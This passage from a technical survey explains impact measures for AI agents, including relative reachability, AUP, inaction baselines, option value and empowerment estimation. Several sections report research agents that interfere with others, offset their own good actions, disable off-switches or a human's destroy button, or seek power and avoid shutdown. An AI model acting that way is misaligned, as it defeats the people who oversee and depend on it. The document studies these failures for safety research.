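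In this form, the bonus would give the agent a reason to interfere, for instance by taking food from someone who is about to eat it so that the food stays available for later tasks. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a reference agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents pursue the same goal, and the real agent gets its reward only when the slower of the two reaches it. The real agent therefore gains nothing by preserving a task that would have become impossible if it had done nothing.

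In a world without chance, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability. In the file example, with γ = 0.9 and without the factors β and D, the five goals are worth 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81 if the agent does nothing, an average of 0.902. If it deletes the file, the first three are worth 0. The last two keep their values of 0.9 and 0.81, because the agent has to wait for the reference agent, and the average falls to 0.342. The difference is 0.56, the same as the relative reachability penalty.

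Krakovna and colleagues compared several bonuses on levels where the agent could damage vases or trap boxes. In the last two levels, the agent had to collect coins, and boxes blocked its way. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

| Level | No bonus | Reversibility bonus | Future tasks, exact | Future tasks, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
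| Two boxes, two coins | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes, three coins | 3 | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

A reward for reversibility works only when the task can be done without irreversible actions. Collecting a coin is irreversible because the coin disappears, so the agent loses the whole bonus with the first coin. After that, the bonus no longer discourages it from pushing boxes against walls. With the future-task bonus, the agent would still lose some of its reward by doing so, and it goes around the boxes.

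As the last row shows, the exact method ran out of memory with just one more box and one more coin. The estimated version uses a neural network to predict how easily the agent can get from a given state to a given goal. It could handle the larger level and prevented about two thirds of the side effects there, but it made mistakes on levels that the exact method solved perfectly. Here β was the highest value at which the agent still did its current task, so choosing it did not require a hidden safety score.

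### A larger test in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test built from Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells. It earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red cells. Green patterns earn it nothing, but they are fragile, and one careless step can start a change that spreads. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. The program generates levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one layout.

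Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a very simple measure, a fixed penalty for every cell that differs from its starting value. On building levels where nothing changes by itself, this is the same as comparing the level with how it would look if the agent had done nothing. Over 100 test levels, the agent completed an average of 48% of its task without the penalty, with an average side-effect score of 0.35 out of a possible 1. With a penalty weight of 1, these figures were 42% and 0.21. With a weight of 2, they were 27% and 0.13, and the agent was usually still on the level when time ran out. Counting changed cells gives the agent no reason to prefer a change it could undo, such as pushing a crate, to a permanent one, such as destroying a pattern.

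Relative reachability is out of the question here, because a SafeLife level has billions of states. Completely random auxiliary goals would not work either, since the agent would take far too long to learn how to pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found a cheaper way to generate a goal:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
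2. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress each view into a single number and to reconstruct the view from it. That number becomes the only auxiliary reward.
3. For a million steps, the agent learns how much of this reward it could attain from different situations.
4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it trains on the real task with the AUP penalty, while the weight rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

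Nobody chose the goal, and it has no obvious meaning. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard training algorithm.

| Task | Side effects, compared with PPO | Task reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
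| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The simple penalty per cell caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks, but the agent also earned less reward. On the last task, the agent with this penalty usually wandered around without earning any reward. Each AUP run took about 8 hours of GPU time, compared with 6 for PPO.

This is the best evidence that an impact measure can work outside toy worlds. AUP needed only one auxiliary goal in a world with billions of states. If it worked by tracking individual states, it should have needed far more goals there than in the small levels. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern reduces how well the agent could do on almost any goal, so a single goal is enough to detect most of the damage.

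The evidence has several weak points, however. The agents in the main comparison were tested on the same eight levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although they stayed below PPO's even when every episode used a new level. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, the opposite of what had happened in the small levels, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. When they defined the auxiliary goal with a random formula applied to the screen instead of the autoencoder, AUP cut side effects by 48% on the task with randomly appearing cells but had little effect on the others. The agent also stopped moving altogether when the penalty's final weight was well above 0.5.

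### Does a penalty need to know what people value?

Turner has also argued that an event has an impact on an agent when it changes how well the agent can get what it wants, regardless of how much it changes the world. If some robots cared only about collecting pebbles, and all their pebbles turned into worthless blocks, it would be a disaster for the robots but wouldn't matter to us. An asteroid striking the Earth would matter to anyone living there, whatever they want. If someone rearranged a group of stars that nobody could ever reach, an enormous amount of matter would move without affecting anyone.

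Turner thinks a penalty does not have to start from human values. The worst accidents, like the asteroid, reduce the ability to pursue nearly any goal, so a penalty can detect them without anyone specifying which goal is right. Leaving values out is also practical, Turner thinks, because designers want a safeguard in case they have described their values wrongly, and a penalty that relied on the same description would probably fail at the same time.

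But a formula that doesn't include values can still depend on judgments about what matters. In the file example, the loss was three states out of five. If the note that replaces the file could have any of a hundred texts, there are 104 states, and deleting the file still removes only three, so the penalty drops from 0.6 to 0.03. The file is as valuable as before, and only the description of the world has changed. Random goals have the same problem. If the description is detailed enough, most of them would be about things like the positions of air molecules. A coarser description would leave out the molecules, but it might also leave out a colourless poisonous gas.

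Relative reachability treats all states equally, which is a problem even when the states are described sensibly. The penalty for deleting the file is 0.6 whether it is an old log or the only copy of someone's wedding photographs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight learned from human feedback, which solves the problem by bringing human values back into the measure. If the three states that contain the file had a weight of 0.01 each, the penalty for deleting it would be 0.03. If they made up 98% of the total weight, the penalty would be 0.98.

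AUP is also limited because it measures what the agent can do, not what people can do. An agent that emails a confidential document to the wrong person can still do almost everything it could do before. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that effects far from the agent may not show up in its auxiliary values. SafeLife doesn't test this because the green patterns are in the same small world as the agent, which can see and touch them.

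A designer can add some knowledge of what matters without describing human values in full. Turner and colleagues propose teaching a factory robot to handle vases, clean and make products, and then using what it has learned as the auxiliary goals for a more ambitious job. The penalty would cover anything that affected those activities, including kinds of damage nobody thought to list. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a later version of AUP that replaces the learned values with any scoring function the designer chooses.

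## What should the agent's effect be compared with?

An agent's measured impact depends on the baseline as much as on the distance measure. Researchers have mostly used three baselines: the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, and the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each can give the agent a reason to do something nobody wants.

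### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, s₀. *Leave no Trace* in effect uses this baseline, because its reset policy tries to restore the starting condition. This works well in a room where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, but if other people are in the room, the agent is also penalized for the changes they make.

Krakovna and colleagues built a level that shows the problem. In a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after every action, and a customer eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can walk through the dish's square, which takes the dish off the belt, or avoid it, and both routes take the same number of steps.

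Suppose the penalty is relative reachability. At the start, the agent can reach many states in which the dish exists. Once the customer has eaten the dish, the agent can reach none of them and is penalised for each one. If the agent takes the dish off the belt, it can still reach most of them. The agent therefore gets the lowest penalty by taking the customer's food, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference, agents with relative reachability or AUP scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the penalties made the behaviour worse. In a shared repository, an agent with this baseline could lower its penalty by locking a file that a colleague was about to delete.

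In their later paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues define interference formally. They remove the task reward, so that the agent collects only the safety bonus, and write W_π(s₀) for the discounted total it can expect from following policy π. If π′ is the policy of doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere when some policy π satisfies

W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

An agent with no task can do better by acting than by doing nothing. The paper's smallest example has two states, which we can read as "dish on the belt" and "dish eaten". If the agent waits, the dish is eaten and can't be restored, but the agent can block this at every step. Suppose two future tasks are equally likely, one for each state, and the discount is 0.9. Waiting then has a value of 0.545 and blocking has a value of 0.95, so the agent blocks.

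Comparing the agent with a reference agent that does nothing removes this incentive, and Krakovna and colleagues proved that this always works in environments without chance. On the sushi level, the exact version of their agent interfered in every episode when it had no reference agent, and never when it had one. Adding the reference agent reduced the neural-network version's average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05.

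The comparison is harder when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of visits. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and it should not break the vase itself on other visits, so it has to know what would have happened on this particular visit. A simulator can replay the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do this outside a simulator.

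### Doing nothing from the start

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed comparing the world with one in which nobody had managed to switch the AI on. They had in mind very powerful systems with simple goals, such as a spam filter that succeeds by shutting down the internet. As in later impact measures, the AI would maximise the value of its task minus a weighted penalty for impact. The task value has an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, so the AI can't offset an enormous impact with an enormous gain.

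To make the comparison definite, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X mean that the signal gets through, and ¬X that it doesn't. One of their formulas for impact is

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Here V_w is a list of millions or billions of facts about a possible world w, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. The list leaves out the positions of atoms, which any action changes. Armstrong and Levinstein hope an AI could not take over the world without disturbing many of the listed facts. Because the measure uses probabilities, it also does not penalize the AI for accidents it cannot foresee. Serving apricots to a capricious voter who then decides a close election may change the result, but it hardly changes the AI's forecast of the result.

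A penalty like this also blocks large effects that people want, such as deflecting an asteroid with a laser. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest splitting the job between two AIs. Each calculates one coordinate for aiming the laser and evaluates outcomes only in worlds where the other AI is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI counts its own impact as low, but together they hit the asteroid. This fails if either AI can detect that the other is running.

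Later researchers mostly replaced "never switched on" with a simpler version, in which the agent is present but does nothing at every step (a "no-op"). Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ, because an agent's mere presence may affect the world. Both versions solve the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway and so the agent is not penalized for it.

But this baseline creates a different bad incentive, known as offsetting. In another level by Krakovna and colleagues, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step and the agent rescues the vase with 17 of the episode's 20 steps left. If it then does nothing more, it keeps 33 of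 its 50 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, it keeps nearly all of them.

Some distance measures avoid offsetting. Relative reachability without a discount doesn't penalise taking the vase off the belt, because that is reversible, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. With a discount, the agent gets a small penalty because the states in which the vase is broken are now a few steps further away, and that is enough to make it put the vase back. A measure that penalises gains as well as losses also leads to offsetting, because saving the vase is a gain.

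### Doing nothing for one step

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to remove offsetting. At each step, the program compares the result of the agent's action with the result of a no-op taken from the same state. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward. After that, the baseline includes the safe vase, so the agent would gain nothing by returning it to the belt. The customer's meal is not a problem either, because it happens whether or not the agent acts.

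Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline with three measures on the sushi level, the vase level and the level where a box can get stuck in a corner. "Yes" in the table means the agent behaved as intended.

| Level | Measure | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sushi | Relative reachability, AUP | Interferes | Yes | Yes |
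| Vase | Unreachability, discounted | Yes | Offsets | Yes |
| Vase | Unreachability, undiscounted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vase | Relative reachability, discounted | Yes | Offsets | Yes |
| Vase | Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vase | Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses and gains | Yes | Offsets | Yes |
| Vase | AUP, losses only | Yes | Sometimes offsets | Yes |
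| Vase | AUP, losses and gains | Yes | Offsets | Yes |
| Box | Unreachability | Traps the box | Traps the box | Traps the box |
| Box | Relative reachability, AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unreachability passes the sushi level for a bad reason. The agent can never return to the starting state there, so it receives the maximum penalty whatever it does and has no reason to touch the dish.

Relative reachability and AUP pass all three levels with the stepwise baseline. An undiscounted version of relative reachability that counts only losses also passes them when the baseline is inaction from the start, but it fails a fourth level, where the agent disables its off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues designed the levels to expose known faults, and they consider passing them a bare minimum.

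The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it because the agent then receives only one penalty for each action and none for staying still.

### Effects that come later

If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When it hits the ground, it also breaks in the stepwise baseline, because that baseline starts with the vase already falling. The agent therefore never receives a penalty for breaking it.

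The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The program simulates two futures, one that begins with the agent's action and one that begins with a no-op, and assumes that the agent does nothing afterwards in either. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over the whole future:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(sₖ)

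where sₖ is the state after k steps of inaction and V is the value that the measure tracks, such as the reachability of some state. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt, where it will break two steps later, and V is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. If the agent leaves the vase alone, the value is 1. The loss is 0.81, whereas comparing only the next states would show no loss at all.

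Rollouts need a model that predicts what will happen from any state if the agent does nothing. An agent that chooses among five actions and looks 20 steps ahead has to predict 100 steps before each move. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model and a shortcut that works only in worlds without chance, so they had no stepwise results for the off-switch level. Rollouts can also mislead. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent jumps, and the rollout assumes it does nothing after taking off, so it doesn't prepare to land. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead.

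Even with perfect rollouts, the stepwise baseline can discourage an agent from preventing harm it has set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a trip to a shop. To leave the house, the agent has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for the broken vase and 1 point for the time it takes to close the door. With the stepwise baseline, it loses the 10 points as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout shows the vase breaking. The broken vase then becomes the default outcome, so closing the door would only raise the total penalty to 11. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent's effect is always compared with a house whose door is shut. Leaving the door open loses 10 points and closing it loses 1, so the agent closes it.

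Closing the door is also offsetting, because it undoes the agent's own earlier action. But saving the vase was the purpose of the first task, while opening the door was only a means of completing the second. Comparing the agent's effect with inaction from the start encourages both kinds of offsetting, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's forum name) proposes two solutions. The first is to keep the baseline of inaction from the start and reward the agent for every step on which the task remains done. If each step with an intact vase earns more than the penalty takes away, the agent has no reason to put the vase back. The second is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the baseline would contain a safe vase. On the way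 to the shop, the agent has earned no reward yet, so the baseline would still contain a closed door. Restarting the baseline works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress.

Lindner and colleagues object to giving the agent a continuing reward. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage, and it gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Some tasks also have no clear moment of completion. They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to protect the consequences of reaching the goal while letting the agent undo everything else. This requires a correct graph and a clear goal.

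Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a short window and compares its plan with doing nothing for the same period. The agent would, for example, close a door it had just opened, but it would have no reason to reverse a change it made long ago, which other people may since have relied on in their decisions. It could still offset its effects within the window, and it would miss harm that appears after the window ends.

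Another flaw of the stepwise baseline, which Armstrong raised in a comment on Vika's post, is that it can give an agent an incentive to restrict its own future choices. Suppose an AUP agent has the auxiliary goal of reaching a red button, and the route to its real goal takes it closer to the button and then away again. The agent is penalized at each step because its distance from the button changes. If it could first disable its ability to turn towards the button, it would be penalized once and could then move without further penalty, even though it never intended to go to the button.

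### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is possible and harmless. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. Inaction from the start has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. Similarly, if an agent has moved half of a company's records to a new database, stopping there may be worse than finishing or never starting.

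Vika stresses that the baseline describes what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor desirable. A designer could replace the no-op with a policy known to be safe, such as following the road, but would have to write one for each kind of task. In the same discussion, Turner suggested training a simpler agent to behave normally and using its actions as the default.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a separate transition rule for the world when nobody deploys the agent, instead of using a no-op. In the driving example, the comparison could then be with a person who keeps driving.

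They use this baseline to measure how bad an outcome is. V^∅ is the expected value, by the designer's own preferences, if there is no agent. V^⊥ is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with those preferences, such as a random arrangement of blocks where a city stood in the game Minecraft. A result V is catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ V^∅ − η · (V^∅ − V^⊥)

In one of their gridworlds, V^∅ is about 7.8 and V^⊥ is 0. An agent that reduces the value to 3.9 has destroyed half of what people had achieved or would later have achieved, so η is 0.5. Knocking over a vase would barely change η. The definition is useful for analysing risk, but it is hard to turn into a penalty because it depends on the designer's true preferences, and an impact measure is supposed to work without them.

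### Challenges that a better baseline would not solve

Lindner and colleagues list unsafe inaction, offsetting and the choice of rollout among the open problems for impact measures. Two years later, Naiff and Goel still found shortcomings in all the main baselines. The other problems on the list would remain even if someone found a safe baseline that allowed only the right kind of offsetting.

One is chaos. If walking across a room can change next month's weather, the real world will soon differ greatly from any baseline, whatever the agent does. A high penalty weight then stops the agent from acting, while a low one may let it cause serious harm. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the agent foresees more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues recommend returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's probabilities. If the chance of rain is 30% whether or not the agent walks, the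 agent is not penalized for the weather. But comparing probabilities conflicts with the lesson of the clumsy visitor. If the visitor would break the vase on 10% of visits, an agent that prevented this and then broke the vase itself on 10% of visits would leave the probability unchanged.

The penalty may also measure the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste beyond what an idle plant would produce. It would choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the poisonous reaction always has the lower penalty.

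Choosing the weight is itself risky. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer who starts with a high weight could lower it in a million small steps with no effect, and that the next step could take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Naiff and Goel add that the agent may foresee long-term effects that its designers don't, so a setting may look safe when it isn't. They also point out that the agent uses the same model of the world to compute the baseline and its own deviation from it, which gives it a reason to distort that model. They found little research on this.

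Lindner and colleagues suggest instead that when the penalty is high, the agent could ask the designer whether the effect is acceptable. The measure would then only need to detect large changes, and a person would judge whether they were harmful.

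## When is it worth keeping options open?

Asking the designer before a high-impact action delays the action. In the 1970s, economists worked out when such a delay is worthwhile. Their central idea is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

### The value of waiting

Suppose an agent can gain 10 by acting now, but there is a 10% chance that the action destroys something worth 60. The expected value of acting now is 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4. The agent could instead wait, which loses 1 but reveals whether the action is destructive. It would then act only if the action is safe, which has a 90% chance. The expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so the agent should wait even though acting now also has a positive expected value.

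This result depends on uncertainty, learning and irreversibility. If the agent already knew that the action was harmless, it would lose 1 by waiting and gain nothing. If waiting revealed nothing, the agent would face the same odds later and end up with 3. And if someone could restore the lost object for less than 20, the agent would do better to act at once and repair any damage.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem for the development of natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that might run through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental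 Economics*, writes the option value as

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where B₀ is the later benefit of preserving the land and B₁ is the later benefit of developing it. The first term is the value of learning and then choosing, and the second is the value of choosing without learning. The difference is never negative, because a planner can always ignore the new information. In the agent's case it is 9 − 4 = 5, which is the most the agent should pay to wait.

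Many choices are matters of degree, such as how many old files an agent should delete today to clear a full disk. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, define the irreversibility effect for such choices: the more a decision-maker expects to learn, the closer the first choice should be to the most flexible one. An agent that will find out tomorrow which files people need should delete no more today than one that won't. Economists have found exceptions, although Narain and colleagues think the genuine ones are probably unimportant in practice. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another.

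Companies face the same choice when they invest. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net value of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a net value of $386. Building now gives up the option to wait, and Dixit and Pindyck, in their 1994 book on investment, count that loss as part of the project's cost. But if the factory cost less than $642, the company should build at once, because the sales it would miss by waiting would be worth more than the option.

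The environmental and financial versions of option value can give different numbers, although Fisher argued that they are equivalent. For the agent, the environmental version gives 5. The financial version gives 4, because the option to wait raises the value of the whole problem from 4 to 8. The difference is the value the agent loses by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, cites a 2014 proof by Traeger that the two concepts are related but distinct.

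Estimates of option value in real decisions vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation. In a survey of 158 people about improving a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of the average amount people would pay.

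### When to pause and when to act

The agent's check may be wrong. Suppose it gives the right answer with probability r, whether or not the action is destructive. A destructive action leaves the agent 50 worse off overall, so if the agent acts only when the check finds no danger, the expected value of waiting is

0.9r × 10 − 0.1(1 − r) × 50 − 1

| Reliability of the check | Value of waiting at a cost of 1 | Highest cost worth paying |
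|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 0 |

Acting now is worth 4, so when waiting for the check reduces the payoff by 1, the agent should wait only if the check is more than about 71% reliable. The formula doesn't apply to the last row, because the agent would act whatever the check showed. A warning from a check that is 60% reliable raises the chance of destruction only from 10% to about 14%, and acting is still worthwhile up to about 17%.

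A check is valuable only because the agent can change its decision afterwards. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that verify stored information before using it, shows that a designer could easily miss this by scoring a check on how much it reduces the expected loss from the action the agent has in mind. That reduction is zero on average, so an agent that used this score would never check anything. For example, if a perfect check finds a loss of 0 nine times out of ten and a loss of 60 once, the average is 6, the same as the expected loss before the check.

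For a language-model agent, waiting often means asking the user a question. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats this as a value-of-information problem, weighing the value of the answer against the interruption and delay. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model scores possible actions against several guesses about what the user wants, and the agent compares acting now with asking first. The comparison includes what the agent would learn by acting, since the user may correct a wrong result. That is a good reason to go ahead with a draft table, which the user can easily change, but not with a bank transfer.

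Some options disappear while the agent waits. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) proposes an "expiring-actions-first" principle, under which a planner first takes actions that are about to become unavailable and leaves lasting ones until it knows more. Delay can also do permanent damage. In the OECD chapter's example of global warming, governments may be unable to recover money they spend on controls, but they may also be unable to reverse the warming that occurs while they wait. Similarly, if an agent finds a colleague's password on a public website, changing it immediately might interrupt the colleague's work, but waiting for permission gives an attacker more time to use it.

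These calculations assume that the agent's choice doesn't affect the odds. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that when it does, as in games against other people, extra information can leave a decision-maker worse off.

### Whose options count?

Relative reachability and AUP also penalize the loss of options, but neither requires an estimate of what those options are worth to people. Suppose the object at risk is worth 6 instead of 60. The agent would gain at least 4 even if it destroyed the object, so it would act no matter what it learned, and the option value is zero. Relative reachability would give the same penalty in both cases if the agent lost access to the same states. It would also apply the penalty when there was nothing left to learn.

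Option value gives more weight to choices that people are likely to want and would gain a lot from. Krakovna and colleagues' future-task bonus comes closer to this than relative reachability or AUP because it is based on what people may want later, but it still weights all tasks equally. Equal weights are a reasonable fallback when designers don't know what people will want. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty's weight loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the reward might be, like the 10% in the example.

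The measures also differ in whose options they count. Arrow and Fisher considered the future benefits of land to society. Impact measures count the agent's own options, so they would not capture the harm if an agent locked its colleagues out of a shared account by changing the password.

### The power-seeking objection

Options are useful for almost any goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in many MDPs, optimal policies for most reward functions keep a wide range of options open, which often includes avoiding being switched off. The theorem is about optimal policies, so it doesn't by itself predict what a trained language model will do. But a designer who rewards an agent for its own options directly gives it an incentive to gather more of them.

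AUP avoids this reward and penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that obtained administrator access would be penalised because it would become better at many auxiliary goals. However, as the off-switch level showed, the penalty can be far too small if the program compares only the next step. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 per step. With a discount of 0.996, disabling the off-switch immediately is worth 250 on this goal and waiting one step first is worth 249, so the difference is only 1. If the program instead compared disabling the switch with being shut down, the difference would be 250.

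The stepwise baseline also treats the agent's existing power as normal. An agent that starts with administrator access receives no penalty for keeping it and may receive one for giving it up.

### Measuring an agent's influence

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence later states. It is usually defined as the greatest possible mutual information between actions and later states, or how much knowing the action could reveal about the state. An agent with four actions that each reliably lead to a different state has an empowerment of 2 bits, which falls to zero if all four lead to the same state. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment to prevent side effects, but Turner and colleagues object that the measure depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions.

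Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA for agents that read and write text. It measures "effective" empowerment, which depends on how the agent actually behaves:

I(a; s* | s) = E[log₂(P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s))]

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s* is the state a random number of steps later. The older approach of counting how often each state occurs works badly with text, because many sentences can describe the same state. EELMA converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Neural networks then learn to pick out the real later observation from a set that includes observations from other runs. They do this with the current observation alone and again with the action added, and the estimate is based on how much the action helps.

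Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a gridworld with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. The agents' empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle when their instructions did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

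They then compared empowerment with task reward on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They used older models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5.

| Environment | Models | Relation between empowerment and reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit, shop administration | 4 | Strong (rank correlation 0.83 to 0.94) |
| WebArena: shopping | 4 | None |
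| τ-bench: airline | 3 | Same order: 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits from smallest to largest model |
| τ-bench: retail | 3 | Reversed |

In the retail test, all three models failed nearly every task, and the smaller ones invented invalid tool calls that produced varied error messages, which EELMA counted as influence. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen left the simulated site in about 40% of its runs, which raised its empowerment but did not help with the task. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation between empowerment and reward was only 0.39.

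Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA could detect when an agent gains access. They removed the automatic login from the shop administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. Typing valid credentials had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. A monitor could use such jumps in empowerment to find important actions without a prepared list.

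None of these experiments measured reversibility, and a high score can even be a sign that an action is irreversible. Suppose an agent chooses at random between two rooms. If the door locks behind it, the choice determines where it will be from then on, so the action has 1 bit of influence. If the doors stay open and the agent keeps moving at random, its first choice soon has little effect on where it is, and the score is lower. But logging in also scored highly, even though a user can usually undo it by logging out. A drop in empowerment after an action might show that the agent has lost options, but not what other people have lost.

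### Preserving people's options

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring human options instead of the agent's. For each goal g that a person might have, they calculate C(g), the probability that the person will achieve it, discounted for delay. The person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone with four possible goals and a 50% chance of achieving whichever one they choose has 0 bits, because the measure squares the probabilities, which favours reliable options. The group score gives extra weight to the people with the least power. The agent doesn't need to know anyone's actual goals, but it needs a model of how people would behave if they had each possible goal.

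An agent with this objective sometimes asks for confirmation before an irreversible action, because the order may have been a mistake. Suppose a person chooses wrongly 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives a value of 0.891 if the agent obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice. The agent should ask only once, because a second question loses more value through delay than it adds by catching mistakes.

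*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to coding assistants. The assistant learns to write only the part of a program that a language model can easily predict, then stops so the programmer can make the next real decision. Helping one person can still reduce someone else's options, as Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner found in the gridworld experiments of *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025).

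Measuring human options does not fully answer the power-seeking objection either. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, an agent makes a person more capable, and the person has one button that pauses the agent and another that destroys it. The agent usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects frequent pauses or the person depends heavily on its help. But under most settings it disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently end the agent's help. Heitzig and Potham proved these results for toy models and leave tests in larger environments to later work.

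## Why is reversibility harder to judge in real environments than in gridworlds?

Relative reachability, AUP and measures of people's power all depend on knowing what an action rules out. In a gridworld, a program can work this out exactly because the designer wrote all the rules. An agent in a command shell or a company's cloud account has to investigate, and the information it needs may be missing, out of date or available only to someone else.

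### What a gridworld supplies

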